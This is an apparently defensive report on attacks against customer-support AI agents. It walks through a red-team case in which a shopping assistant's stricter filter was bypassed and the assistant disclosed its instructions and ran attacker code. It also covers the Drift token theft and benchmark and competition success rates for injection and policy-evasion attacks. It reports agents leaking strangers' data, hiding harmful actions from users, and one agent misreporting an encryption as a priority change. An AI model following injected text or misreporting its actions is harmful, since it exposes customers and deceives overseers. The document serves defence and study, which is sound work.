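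1. The assistant's product-comparison feature could fetch outside web pages, so the researchers could put their own text in front of the model.
2. The main chat box had a filter that kept conversations to shopping. The app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering, and the researchers used it to get around the stricter filter.
3. The assistant disclosed part of its internal instructions and information about its tools.
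4. A further input, according to Rein, made the agent's backend run the researchers' code.
5. The researchers found keys for Google Maps in the mobile app's traffic, which they had decrypted.

They did all this through the public app, without a privileged account. Rein found the flaws on 12 March and reported them the next day. The retailer had still not fixed them when Rein published its findings on 16 July, 125 days after the report.

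Rein set out to show that companies rely too much on LLM gateways, which inspect a model's prompts and answers but not the tool calls an agent makes after accepting a prompt. The same gap let Zenity's Copilot Studio agent e-mail out its records.

The five stages support that conclusion unevenly. The weaker search field is a gap in coverage that the retailer could close by filtering both fields the same way. The Maps keys involve no AI, since anyone can inspect an app's traffic on their own device. Running code on the backend is the most serious finding, but it's also the one conventional tools are most likely to notice, because malware detectors look for unexpected programs. How bad it was depends on what the code could reach, which the account doesn't include. Rein's researchers accessed no data beyond their own test session.

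Gateways can also miss what an agent does on somebody else's platform. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) points out that an agent inside Salesforce can read CRM records and write comments on cases without sending anything through a gateway its owner controls. Attackers can get in through the gateway itself. In March 2026 they planted malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The packages were available for about forty minutes, and the security firm CloudSEK later estimated that more than 2,500 organisations had been exposed.

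### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers exploited a chat agent's far-reaching access without deceiving the agent. Companies put the agent, Drift, on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for it, credentials that let one program into another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers stole these tokens and used them to enter Drift customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

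The theft began months earlier. The Record reported that someone had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June, and later took the tokens from Drift's servers at Amazon Web Services. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft didn't explain how the intruder got into the account or the servers.

The attackers copied support cases, customer accounts, user lists and sales deals. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud service keys. Customers often paste these into support tickets. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

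Cloudflare also published a detailed timeline:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen credential and lists the kinds of records in it |
| 13 August | The attacker studies the structure of support cases and runs a broad query on them |
| 14 August | The attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, studies how staff handle cases, and checks Salesforce's usage limits |
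| 16 August | The attacker counts the cases |
| 17 August | The attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The attacker connected from rented servers directly to Salesforce. The web application firewalls that Cloudflare sells could not have helped, because the traffic did not have to cross Cloudflare's network.

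Salesforce's records still contained signs of misuse. A website chat agent normally has little reason to count every account or export every case. The last login came from a different hosting company, and some requests carried the names of unfamiliar programs. The earlier logins may have looked more routine because they came from Amazon's cloud, which Drift also used.

Misleading an agent with text leaves fewer signs than the Drift theft did, because the agent connects from its usual address with its usual software. Even in the Drift case, Cloudflare began responding only when its vendors called, six days after the export.

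### How far the agent resembles an insider

Security teams already deal with people who misuse a valid login. An employee who sells a customer list reads records that their job lets them read, and a firewall doesn't stop them either. Companies respond by limiting what each employee can open and watching for large exports, and both measures also make sense for an agent.

Some companies give agents access that few employees would get. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of test attacks on two assistants in daily use at work. The assistants acted with the broad rights of their service accounts instead of those of the employee who was asking. In Slack threads with several people, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data.

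A hijacked agent differs from a malicious insider in motive. Investigators who suspect an insider look for debts, a grudge or a new job with a competitor. A hijacked agent has none of these and is more like an honest employee deceived by a con artist. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can't deter it.

A deceived employee may become suspicious and warn colleagues, but an agent usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. An attacker can therefore try again with new wording, and wording that works on one copy of the agent may work on all of them. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy does not fix this. Withdrawing its access can also fail. Beede found that access to GitHub continued after someone had explicitly disconnected it.

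Investigators can't rely on an agent's own report of what it did. TrendAI's ticket agent encrypted a customer table but reported only that it had set a priority. However, a company can record everything an agent reads before it acts, which it can't do with a person, and that record is the best basis for detection.

### What a company can detect

A log that records each tool call with the text that prompted it would show the shop that a stranger's ticket came just before the 200 lookups. TrendAI warns that connectors don't necessarily keep such a log, so companies may have to set one up themselves.

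Researchers have tried to make that link automatically. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests what drives a risky call by leaving out one piece of text at a time. If the agent tries to issue a refund, the software checks how much the decision depends on the customer's request and how much on, say, a checkout note. When the note matters more, the software treats it as a likely attack and cleans it. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly separates calls that the user's task justifies from calls that depend on outside text for more than facts and details.

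Legitimate tool calls also depend on outside text. For example, an agent may refund a kettle because a help page allows it, and might not do so without that page. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a method for checking an agent's tool calls against a plan. A model writes the plan from the user's objective and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in about six microseconds. A second model reviews the calls that are still flagged, without seeing any tool results, so text hidden in those results can't reach it directly. For an agent that sorts tickets, the plan would include setting a priority but not reading 200 orders.

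All three methods assume the user is honest. At Meta and in Tenable's test, the attacker was the user, so the attacker's own request would have justified the call.

Counting rows is much simpler and works regardless of who the attacker is. If the shop's tickets normally need two or three lookups, an alarm at ten would catch the theft of 200 addresses. TrendAI prefers fixed limits like this to software that learns an agent's normal behaviour, because an agent can handle the same request in different ways and this variation sets off false alarms. An attacker can stay under the limit by taking a few records at a time, but the theft then takes longer and needs more tickets.

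The clearest sign that a support agent is being misused is that one customer's session accesses another customer's data. Answering an honest question almost never requires a stranger's order. *BACGUARD* (2026) looks for this kind of access in requests to web applications and raised no false alarms on 1,732 realistic requests. The true rate could still be as high as 0.22%, or 22 false alarms a day in a shop with 10,000 daily lookups. The result doesn't measure how many attacks get through. The check also requires ownership data for each record, and in a Slack thread with several people it may be unclear whose session it is.

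Different attacks leave different signs:

| Sign | 200 addresses taken through a ticket | A stranger's delivery address changed through a ticket | Drift token theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call linked to an attacker's text | Yes | Yes | No, the attacker bypassed the agent |
| Unusual number of rows | Yes | No | Yes |
| One customer's session touching another's data | Yes | Yes | No, there was no customer session |
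| Login from an unfamiliar address | No | No | Yes |

Detectors trained on examples can do very well on their own tests. *DriftNet* (2026), unrelated to Salesloft's product, examines an agent's whole sequence of steps and made 26 errors in 1,722 runs. Of the 12 attacks it missed, 11 were delayed or partial hijacks, with one or two bad steps in an otherwise normal run. An attack that changed a single delivery address would look much like these.

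Results from a benchmark may not carry over to a company, mainly because real attacks are rarer. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest conversations that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate conversations. If 2% of 10,000 conversations are attacks, the detector raises 180 real alerts and 490 false ones, so about 27% of its alerts are real. If only 0.1% are attacks, fewer than 2% of its alerts are real.

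*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge an agent's actions. With an openly available model, most of its alerts would be false if 2% of runs were attacks. Simpler detectors that the researchers trained themselves transferred poorly from one benchmark to another. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own conversations before it trusts a published score.

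Failed tool calls can give an earlier warning. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine their text, and advises companies to watch for these failures. For example, row-level security would return 200 empty results to the shop's agent. At that point the attack would have obtained no data, and an employee could still read the attacker's ticket.

Alerts that an employee must act on may come too late to stop a theft, since an export like the one from Cloudflare can finish in three minutes. The attacker deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and could tell its customers what the attacker had taken. The shop should keep its own log where the agent's service account can't change or delete it.

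## How often the attacks succeed, and what is known of real use

How much a shop should spend on logs and alarms depends on how often people attack its agent and how often they succeed. Researchers have measured success rates many times since 2025. Their results range from under 1% to 80%, largely because they measured different things. There is much less evidence about real attempts.

### Customers who want more than the rules allow

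A customer can get an undeserved refund with a persuasive story and no technical skill. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested how well agents resist such stories. They adapted the τ-bench simulation, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. They kept 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They also took 30 ordinary shop requests and added a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity first.

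The attacker was CRAFT, a team of language models that reads the company's policy, works out which facts would get the request refused, and plans a conversation that leaves those facts out. It may also add false claims, such as that the customer bought insurance. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specific forbidden action, not if it got confused and did nothing.

With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of the airline conversations and 2.5% of the shop conversations. A simulated customer who simply asked, with no planning or knowledge of the policy, succeeded in 42.5% of the airline conversations. Much of CRAFT's success therefore came from the agent not reliably following its rules, even when nobody was trying to trick it.

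The shop agents probably did better because they only had to use a tool to verify identity, whereas the airline agents had to judge whether a customer's story was true. Even so, Qwen2.5 acted without verification in 31.7% of the shop conversations.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covered more kinds of business in less depth. Zhang wrote 100 messages, across ten settings, in which a customer seeks undeserved benefits, and sent them to five models. Each model replied once to each message, and two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored from 0 to 5 how far the reply gave in. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

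Airline support was again the weakest, with attacks succeeding about 56% of the time. A hotel front desk came next at 28%, followed by a shopping hotline, a bank and a car dealer at between 13% and 17%. A healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace had among the lowest rates. Among the models, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5, at 22.5%, did considerably worse than the older GPT-4o, at 8.5%.

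I wouldn't rely much on the ranking of businesses, because there were only about ten messages for each. The agents also had no tools, so a reply that promised a refund counted as a success even though the agent couldn't issue one.

### Plain requests for confidential data

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would refuse direct requests for confidential data. They filled two Salesforce systems with invented business records, then asked agents for other customers' details, internal figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished prices. The agents should have refused every request, but nine models refused between 0% and 2.9% of them.

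The agents may have leaked data less than 97% of the time, because the judge, GPT-4o, checked only whether the agent refused or otherwise indicated that the information was confidential. An agent that searched for a phone number and didn't find it got the same mark as one that gave the number out. Even the best agent completed only 58% of the ordinary single-request tasks, so many of the confidential requests may have produced nothing useful.

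The standard instructions also lacked explicit guidelines on confidentiality. When Huang and colleagues added some, GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the requests and GPT-4o mini 62.9%, but Llama 4 Maverick refused only 1.7%. The guidelines worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused 47.9%. Some models also performed worse on their tasks with the guidelines in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on customer-facing tasks, for example, fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

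Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes a smaller test from 2026 that used a newer model. A developer built an imitation shop, gave its agent tools to look up and cancel orders, and asked about a stranger's order. The most advanced of three models refused every request to cancel the order but completed every request to read it. The title of the developer's own write-up identifies that model as Sonnet 5 and gives the count as 100 out of 100. A smaller open-weight model leaked the order less consistently.

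Pixelworx is a web agency that sells this kind of software work, and its account is second-hand. The result is still plausible, because cancelling a stranger's order looks harmful, while looking one up is routine for the agent. The attacker needs no skill and only one attempt, as with order 4472 at the kitchen shop.

### Two public competitions

People competing for money find attacks that scripts miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, including some set in customer support. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had asked for.

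The published success rate of 12.7% is a share of user sessions. The rate per attempt is about 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. Both figures are correct, but they differ nearly fourfold, so quoting either without its unit can mislead readers about how safe the models are.

Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct injection in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is a risk for agents that read tickets and e-mails, because a model that refuses a customer's instructions in the chat may still follow them when they arrive in a record.

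The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them on most models. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with texts that have already worked somewhere. Someone starting from nothing would have a harder time, but many of the attacks also worked on models they weren't written for, so attackers can reuse what others have found.

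A successor competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

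Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. I think that is only partly right, because participants also had to hide the attack from the user. The attack would be easier without that requirement, as when a ticket reaches an agent at night with no employee reading along.

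Both competitions tested 2025's models, and developers have released newer ones since, so a company can't use these rates to judge how safe its current model is. A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In both competitions, capability was only weakly linked to resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both capable and the easiest of the 13 models to attack. A company choosing a model should look for injection results on that exact version, in the developer's system card (the safety report released with a model) or an independent evaluation. It should also check how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt after a failure.

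### Why the percentages don't line up

| Test | Attacker | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakash and colleagues | A team of models that knows the policy, over up to 30 turns | The agent carries out a forbidden action | GPT-4o: 70% (airline), 2.5% (shop) |
| Zhang | One scripted message | A judge scores the reply 4 or 5 | 6.5% to 26.5%, by model |
| Huang and colleagues | Nobody; a plain request | No attack to score; the test counts refusals | 0% to 2.9% refused |
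| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | People competing for prizes | A policy violation, counted per session | 12.7% overall |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People competing for prizes | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user, counted per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |

Attack success rates depend greatly on the test set-up. Against GPT-4o, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of airline conversations, while Zhang's messages succeeded in 8.5% of cases. CRAFT had the policy and could continue the conversation, whereas Zhang sent a single message and averaged the results over ten businesses.

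Success rates from the two competitions cannot show whether defenses improved, because the scenarios, models and rules all changed. Across all models, 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in its successor. The 27.1% for indirect injection is not comparable with the later 8.5% either, and it also counts sessions. The memory attacks' high success rates cannot be compared with other results because they came from agents with nearly empty memories. Comparisons are much safer within one test, where every model faced the same kind of attack.

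### What a low success rate is worth

An attacker who fails can try again, as with guesses at a six-digit code. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts all fail about 5% of the time, so the attacker gets through about 95% of the time. The table applies the formula to the best and worst rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with 1% for comparison:

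| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 8.5% | 8 | 34 |

Here, an attacker needs about 17 times as many messages against a more resistant model. The added protection is useful, but an attacker with a script can send 598 messages with little difficulty.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts usually aren't. CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of airline conversations, so four independent tries would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The measured figure was 85%, or 17 of 20 scenarios. Some requests were harder than others, and repeating a hard one helped less than the formula predicts.

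Whether repeated attempts on the same agent succeed independently matters a lot to a company that an attacker has singled out, but hardly at all to an attacker who tries every company. Suppose 100 shops have agents that give in to 1% of attempts on average. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries one shop 300 times will probably get in. If one agent always gives in and the other 99 never do, 300 attempts on a shop picked at random have only a 1% chance of getting in. An attacker who sends one message to each of the 100 shops should expect one success in either case.

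Attackers can also learn from failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no clear speeding up or slowing down. But that result pools hundreds of people with different skills, so it is weak evidence of whether one determined attacker would improve against one agent. CRAFT didn't adjust its approach between runs.

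Rate limits reduce *n*. If the kitchen shop allows five conversations per customer per day, 300 attempts take 60 days from one account but only one day from 60 accounts. A public web form may not require an account at all.

Detection can help more than a rate limit, because it can end the attack. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability *d* that the shop notices and blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

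*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure carries a 5% chance of detection, an attacker who is permanently blocked once detected succeeds only about 17% of the time, however many attempts they are willing to make. Without detection, a patient attacker succeeds eventually. If a blocked attacker can return under another name and the shop doesn't recognise the wording, they get another 17% chance.

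### From demonstrations to crime

None of these rates measures how often criminals attack support agents. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections were demonstrations, many of them on systems the researchers had built themselves. De Ceukelaire's findings in live agents are stronger evidence, but they came from the kind of testing that bounty programmes invite, not from criminal attacks.

Real attackers took over Instagram accounts and stole data through Drift's access to Salesforce, but on the available evidence, neither crime depended on prompt injection.

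Evidence of criminal interest in indirect injection comes mainly from the public web. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI crawlers away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them apparently experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found a mixture of harmless and malicious text.

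The number of pages Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its search also started from well-known phrases, so it could easily miss an attack written as a polite false statement.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. Some were aimed at customer-support agents, but not all of them were malicious, since the total includes site owners' attempts to protect their content or detect bots. When the researchers tested 13 models on such pages, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among the smaller models reading plain text.

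These scans of the public web show that people are planting instructions for AI systems. They can't measure how many of these instructions are in companies' support queues, because support agents mostly read tickets, forms and e-mails that aren't on the public web.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. The malicious intent is clear, but finding the text doesn't prove that any agent sent money.

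In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools for sale on closed criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that put injections into e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. It also cited a case of real criminal use from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, although the target wasn't a support agent. A scam page contained hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

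Advertisements don't show that the tools work, and Proofpoint doubted whether an agent would even read the text that one tool hid in a PDF. It also wrote that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation, and suggested that criminals had little reason to switch to it while deceiving people remained so effective. I find this explanation fairly convincing for 2026, but it depends on how many agents can move money or open customer records, and that number is growing.

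Proofpoint, too, sells a product that defends against indirect injection, and its marketing advertises a detection rate of 99.999%. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, the head of Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company, predicted that attacks on agents would become "the No. 1 attack vector". He may be right, but his company benefits if customers believe him. Proofpoint's admission that there is little observed exploitation deserves more weight, because it goes against the company's interest.

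The companies that sell agents have the opposite incentive. Their statements that they know of no exploitation may be true but are weak evidence, especially if their customers' logs don't connect a tool call to the text that caused it. Victims who notice an attack may not report it. Breach-notification laws made Meta disclose the Instagram takeovers, but these laws generally concern personal data, so a shop whose agent is tricked into issuing forty false refunds can usually write off the money without telling anyone.

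Security vendors' publicity increases the number of known attack methods, while poor logs and unreported incidents reduce the number of known victims, so these biases don't cancel out. The low count of confirmed crimes is therefore weak evidence that few have happened. It is better evidence against very large thefts, because stolen customer records tend to turn up for sale or in an extortion demand, and somebody then has to explain where they came from. Small frauds leave no such trail, and a company may have recorded them as ordinary refunds.

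## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

A shop can limit in advance how much money a deceived agent can lose, even if it never learns how often small frauds succeed. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool the model can call, and to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model. The kitchen shop can rebuild its agent on that assumption in three steps.

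### Step one: tie every tool to the signed-in customer

As in the identity checks for e-mail, the shop's software now attaches the customer's identity to every tool call, so the model can neither choose it nor change it. On the website, the identity comes from the login session:

```
BEFORE
lookup_order(order)
    return database.find(order)              # can read every order
change_email(account, new_address)           # model picks the account

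AFTER
lookup_order(order)
    database.set_customer(session.customer)  # from the login, not the chat
    return database.find(order)              # row-level security applies
change_email(new_address)
    account = session.customer
```

A request for order 4472 now returns nothing, no matter what the customer writes or how often the agent calls the tool. When the agent handles a ticket, the software must use the identity of the person who filed it, not the employee who opened it. A visitor with no account gets only public tools, such as help-page search.

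Stack Overflow recommends limiting the agent's credentials by purpose and time as well. A short-lived token for summarising a customer's tickets shouldn't work for refunding their last order.

Most remaining harms involve the customer's own account. A dishonest customer can still talk the agent into refunding an undamaged kettle. A stranger can also put text in a customer's order, such as a gift note, that gets the agent to change the account's e-mail address, which may let the stranger take over the account.

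### Step two: put the limits in ordinary code

The shop now moves its rules out of the model's instructions and into the tools. The refund tool checks the order date, pays no more than the customer paid, and sends the money only to the original payment method. A gift note might still trigger a refund, but its author wouldn't receive the money. The shop changes an e-mail address only after someone confirms the change from the old address. Stack Overflow warns that a confirmation step provides no control if the model can satisfy it by writing the right words.

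Suppose the shop also limits automatic refunds to $50 per account in any 30 days. An attacker who has completely fooled the model asks for $38 for the kettle, and the tool pays. The attacker then asks for $20 for a whisk, which would bring the total to $58, so the tool refuses and passes the request to an employee.

An attacker with many accounts can take $50 from each, so the shop adds a cap of $1,000 a day on all automatic refunds together. With *k* accounts, the largest possible loss over 30 days is the smaller of $50 × *k* and $1,000 × 30:

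| Attacker's accounts | $50 limit only | With the daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

These limits hold even if every attack on the model succeeds, which no filter or training method can guarantee. But the tool has to check the refund total and record the new refund as a single operation. Otherwise, if two chats open at the same moment, the tool could read a total of zero for both and pay $50 in each.

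These limits also delay some honest customers. Someone with a broken $85 pan has to wait for an employee, and an attacker can use up the daily cap just to make everyone else wait.

A company with a long written policy may not want to program every rule by hand. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model propose rules from such a policy, then used ordinary software to repair or reject the faulty ones. In one serious case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two tools needed to authenticate them. Of the proposed airline rules, 37% had structural faults like this.

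In a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service simulation, the corrected rules reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, while task success held steady or improved. The airline's 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the customer-confirmation rule, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. About one in fifteen of the shop's record changes still broke policy, so a company should itself write its most important limits, such as the $50 one.

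Some rules are best enforced inside the database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes FlowGuard, which rewrites each query so that the database enforces rules about where data comes from and how it may change. For example, a rule can let a user's status go from "created" to "verified" and block every other change. The kitchen shop could use such a rule to stop its agent from changing a "refunded" order back to "paid".

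FlowGuard can also withhold any row that nobody has marked as safe for a model to read. That suits a product catalogue better than a support queue, where almost every row is new text from a stranger. Summers and colleagues measured only speed, not resistance to attacks, and found almost no slowdown on most queries. Their rules cover single queries, not data that passes through several queries.

After step two, a deceived agent can still issue refunds within the limits, make false promises, and put the customer's own data into a link or image. It can also make a permitted change with the wrong content, such as a new delivery address on the customer's own order.

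### Step three: separate reading from choosing tools

The remaining indirect attacks work because one model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to divide that work. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

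Their customer-service example is a furniture shop's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They compare three designs:

- **A topic check.** A classifier decides whether each message is about furniture. It gives one answer for the whole message, so an attacker can combine a question about a sofa with something else.
- **An action selector.** The software compares the message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. The result goes straight to the customer, and the model never reads it.
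- **Context minimisation.** The model turns the customer's message into a database query. The software then deletes the message before the model writes the answer, so the customer's wording can't influence how the model presents the result.

For the kitchen shop, the action selector would be the safest of these. It could start a return for the kettle, and a malicious note in the order record would have no effect because no model would read it. But it would reject requests its designers hadn't foreseen, and it couldn't read an order and explain why a refund was smaller than expected.

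Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider prompt injection through the furniture shop's own documents unlikely, as long as those documents don't include product reviews. A shop whose agent reads tickets, gift notes or forum posts can't assume this.

A less restrictive approach lets the agent read data but fixes beforehand which changes it will make. In *CapLite* (2026), a planner sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and commits to a list of calls that change something. Another component then looks up information and can adapt its searches to what it finds, but it can't add, remove or reorder those calls. If the customer asks for a refund on order 4471, instructions hidden in a gift note can't add a change of e-mail address. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no call that broke the policy.

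### CaMeL

An attacker can still change the values used in a fixed plan. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a document that a hotel requested to the address in the hotel's enquiry. The planned actions are correct, but whoever wrote the enquiry influences which document the agent sends and where.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL was designed for this problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models. For the hotel, it would work like this:

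1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but not the enquiry. It writes a short program that fetches the enquiry, finds the address and the document, and sends the e-mail.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the enquiry and returns an address and a document name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
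4. Before the e-mail goes out, a rule compares the tags. The hotel may read the price list, so the software sends it. If the enquiry has tricked the quarantined model into naming the customer list, the software stops the message.

Willison's original design had no tags, so the agent would have sent the customer list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this weakness with a formal model, in which an injection can't add a call but can get private notes into a reply that the plan already included. The tags prevent this, but an attacker who can see the contents of a blocked call may still learn something from them, so an error message should name only the tool.

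*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable when the user is the shop's employee, but not when the user is a customer in the chat, who may be the attacker. The privileged model would plan whatever the customer asked for, and the shop would depend on the limits from steps one and two.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so a plan can fail halfway through. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. The shop could require approval on every path to a refund above $50, and a plan that broke this rule would go back to the model for repair. The method simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

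SPA, the system in which Girrens and Wang enforced labels on stored memories, also writes a complete plan first. It gives each value one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. A summary of an untrusted e-mail stays untrusted, so a model can't make an attacker's text trusted by rewording it.

On single requests, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time with SPA's fixed plan alone. Enforcing the labels stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, a loss similar to the one in the memory tests. The labels added little protection here because the benchmark's attacks mostly tried to redirect the agent, which the fixed plan already prevents. They matter more when an attacker leaves the plan alone and swaps a bank account number.

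SPA never tells the planner why it rejected a plan, because an attacker might exploit repeated attempts. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) instead explains each refusal to the agent. In the paper's example, a user wants to reorder a shirt, and an e-mail tells the agent to buy diet pills as well. The software detects that the product number came from the e-mail rather than the order history, blocks the purchase and directs the agent to the history.

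Across four benchmarks, this method cut attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task success by as much as 12.7%. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Summers and colleagues generated rules for each benchmark task and used some hand-written ones as examples, whereas a shop has to write its rules before it knows what customers will ask.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT. The agent writes its actions as a program, which a compiler checks before it runs. A wrapper around private data lets the program process the data but not print or send it. In 131 trials on each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Eleven of those trials involved a dishonest user, a case that CaMeL and SPA exclude. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in eight of the eleven.

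TACIT also did slightly better than ordinary tool calls on simulated airline and shop support, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points across three models. Those tests contained no attacks, so they show that the method doesn't hinder support work but not that it would stop a dishonest customer. Odersky and colleagues don't claim that it prevents mistakes, and an agent could still issue a permitted refund for the wrong reason.

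*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps most private data away from the model. The model receives a short summary and a reference number, and a separate program fetches the real record only when it carries out an approved action.

The table compares these designs, mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the e-mails, files and web pages that an office assistant reads:

| Design | Attack success, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Outside its claims |
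|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as reported by Yu and colleagues | 0% with it, for some models | 84% → 77% in its main test | A dishonest user |
| SPA labels, Girrens and Wang | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% | A dishonest user, jailbreaks, side channels |
| NOMOS on banking tasks, Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | What the agent says, as opposed to what it does |
| SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% | Mistaken actions that the rules permit |
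| TACIT, Odersky and colleagues, MiniMax M2.5 | 8.4% → 0% (leaks, own test) | 75.1% → 77.5% (shop support) | Wrong results, timing channels, outside programs |

The rows come from tests with different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. For example, Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced task success by between 3 and 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

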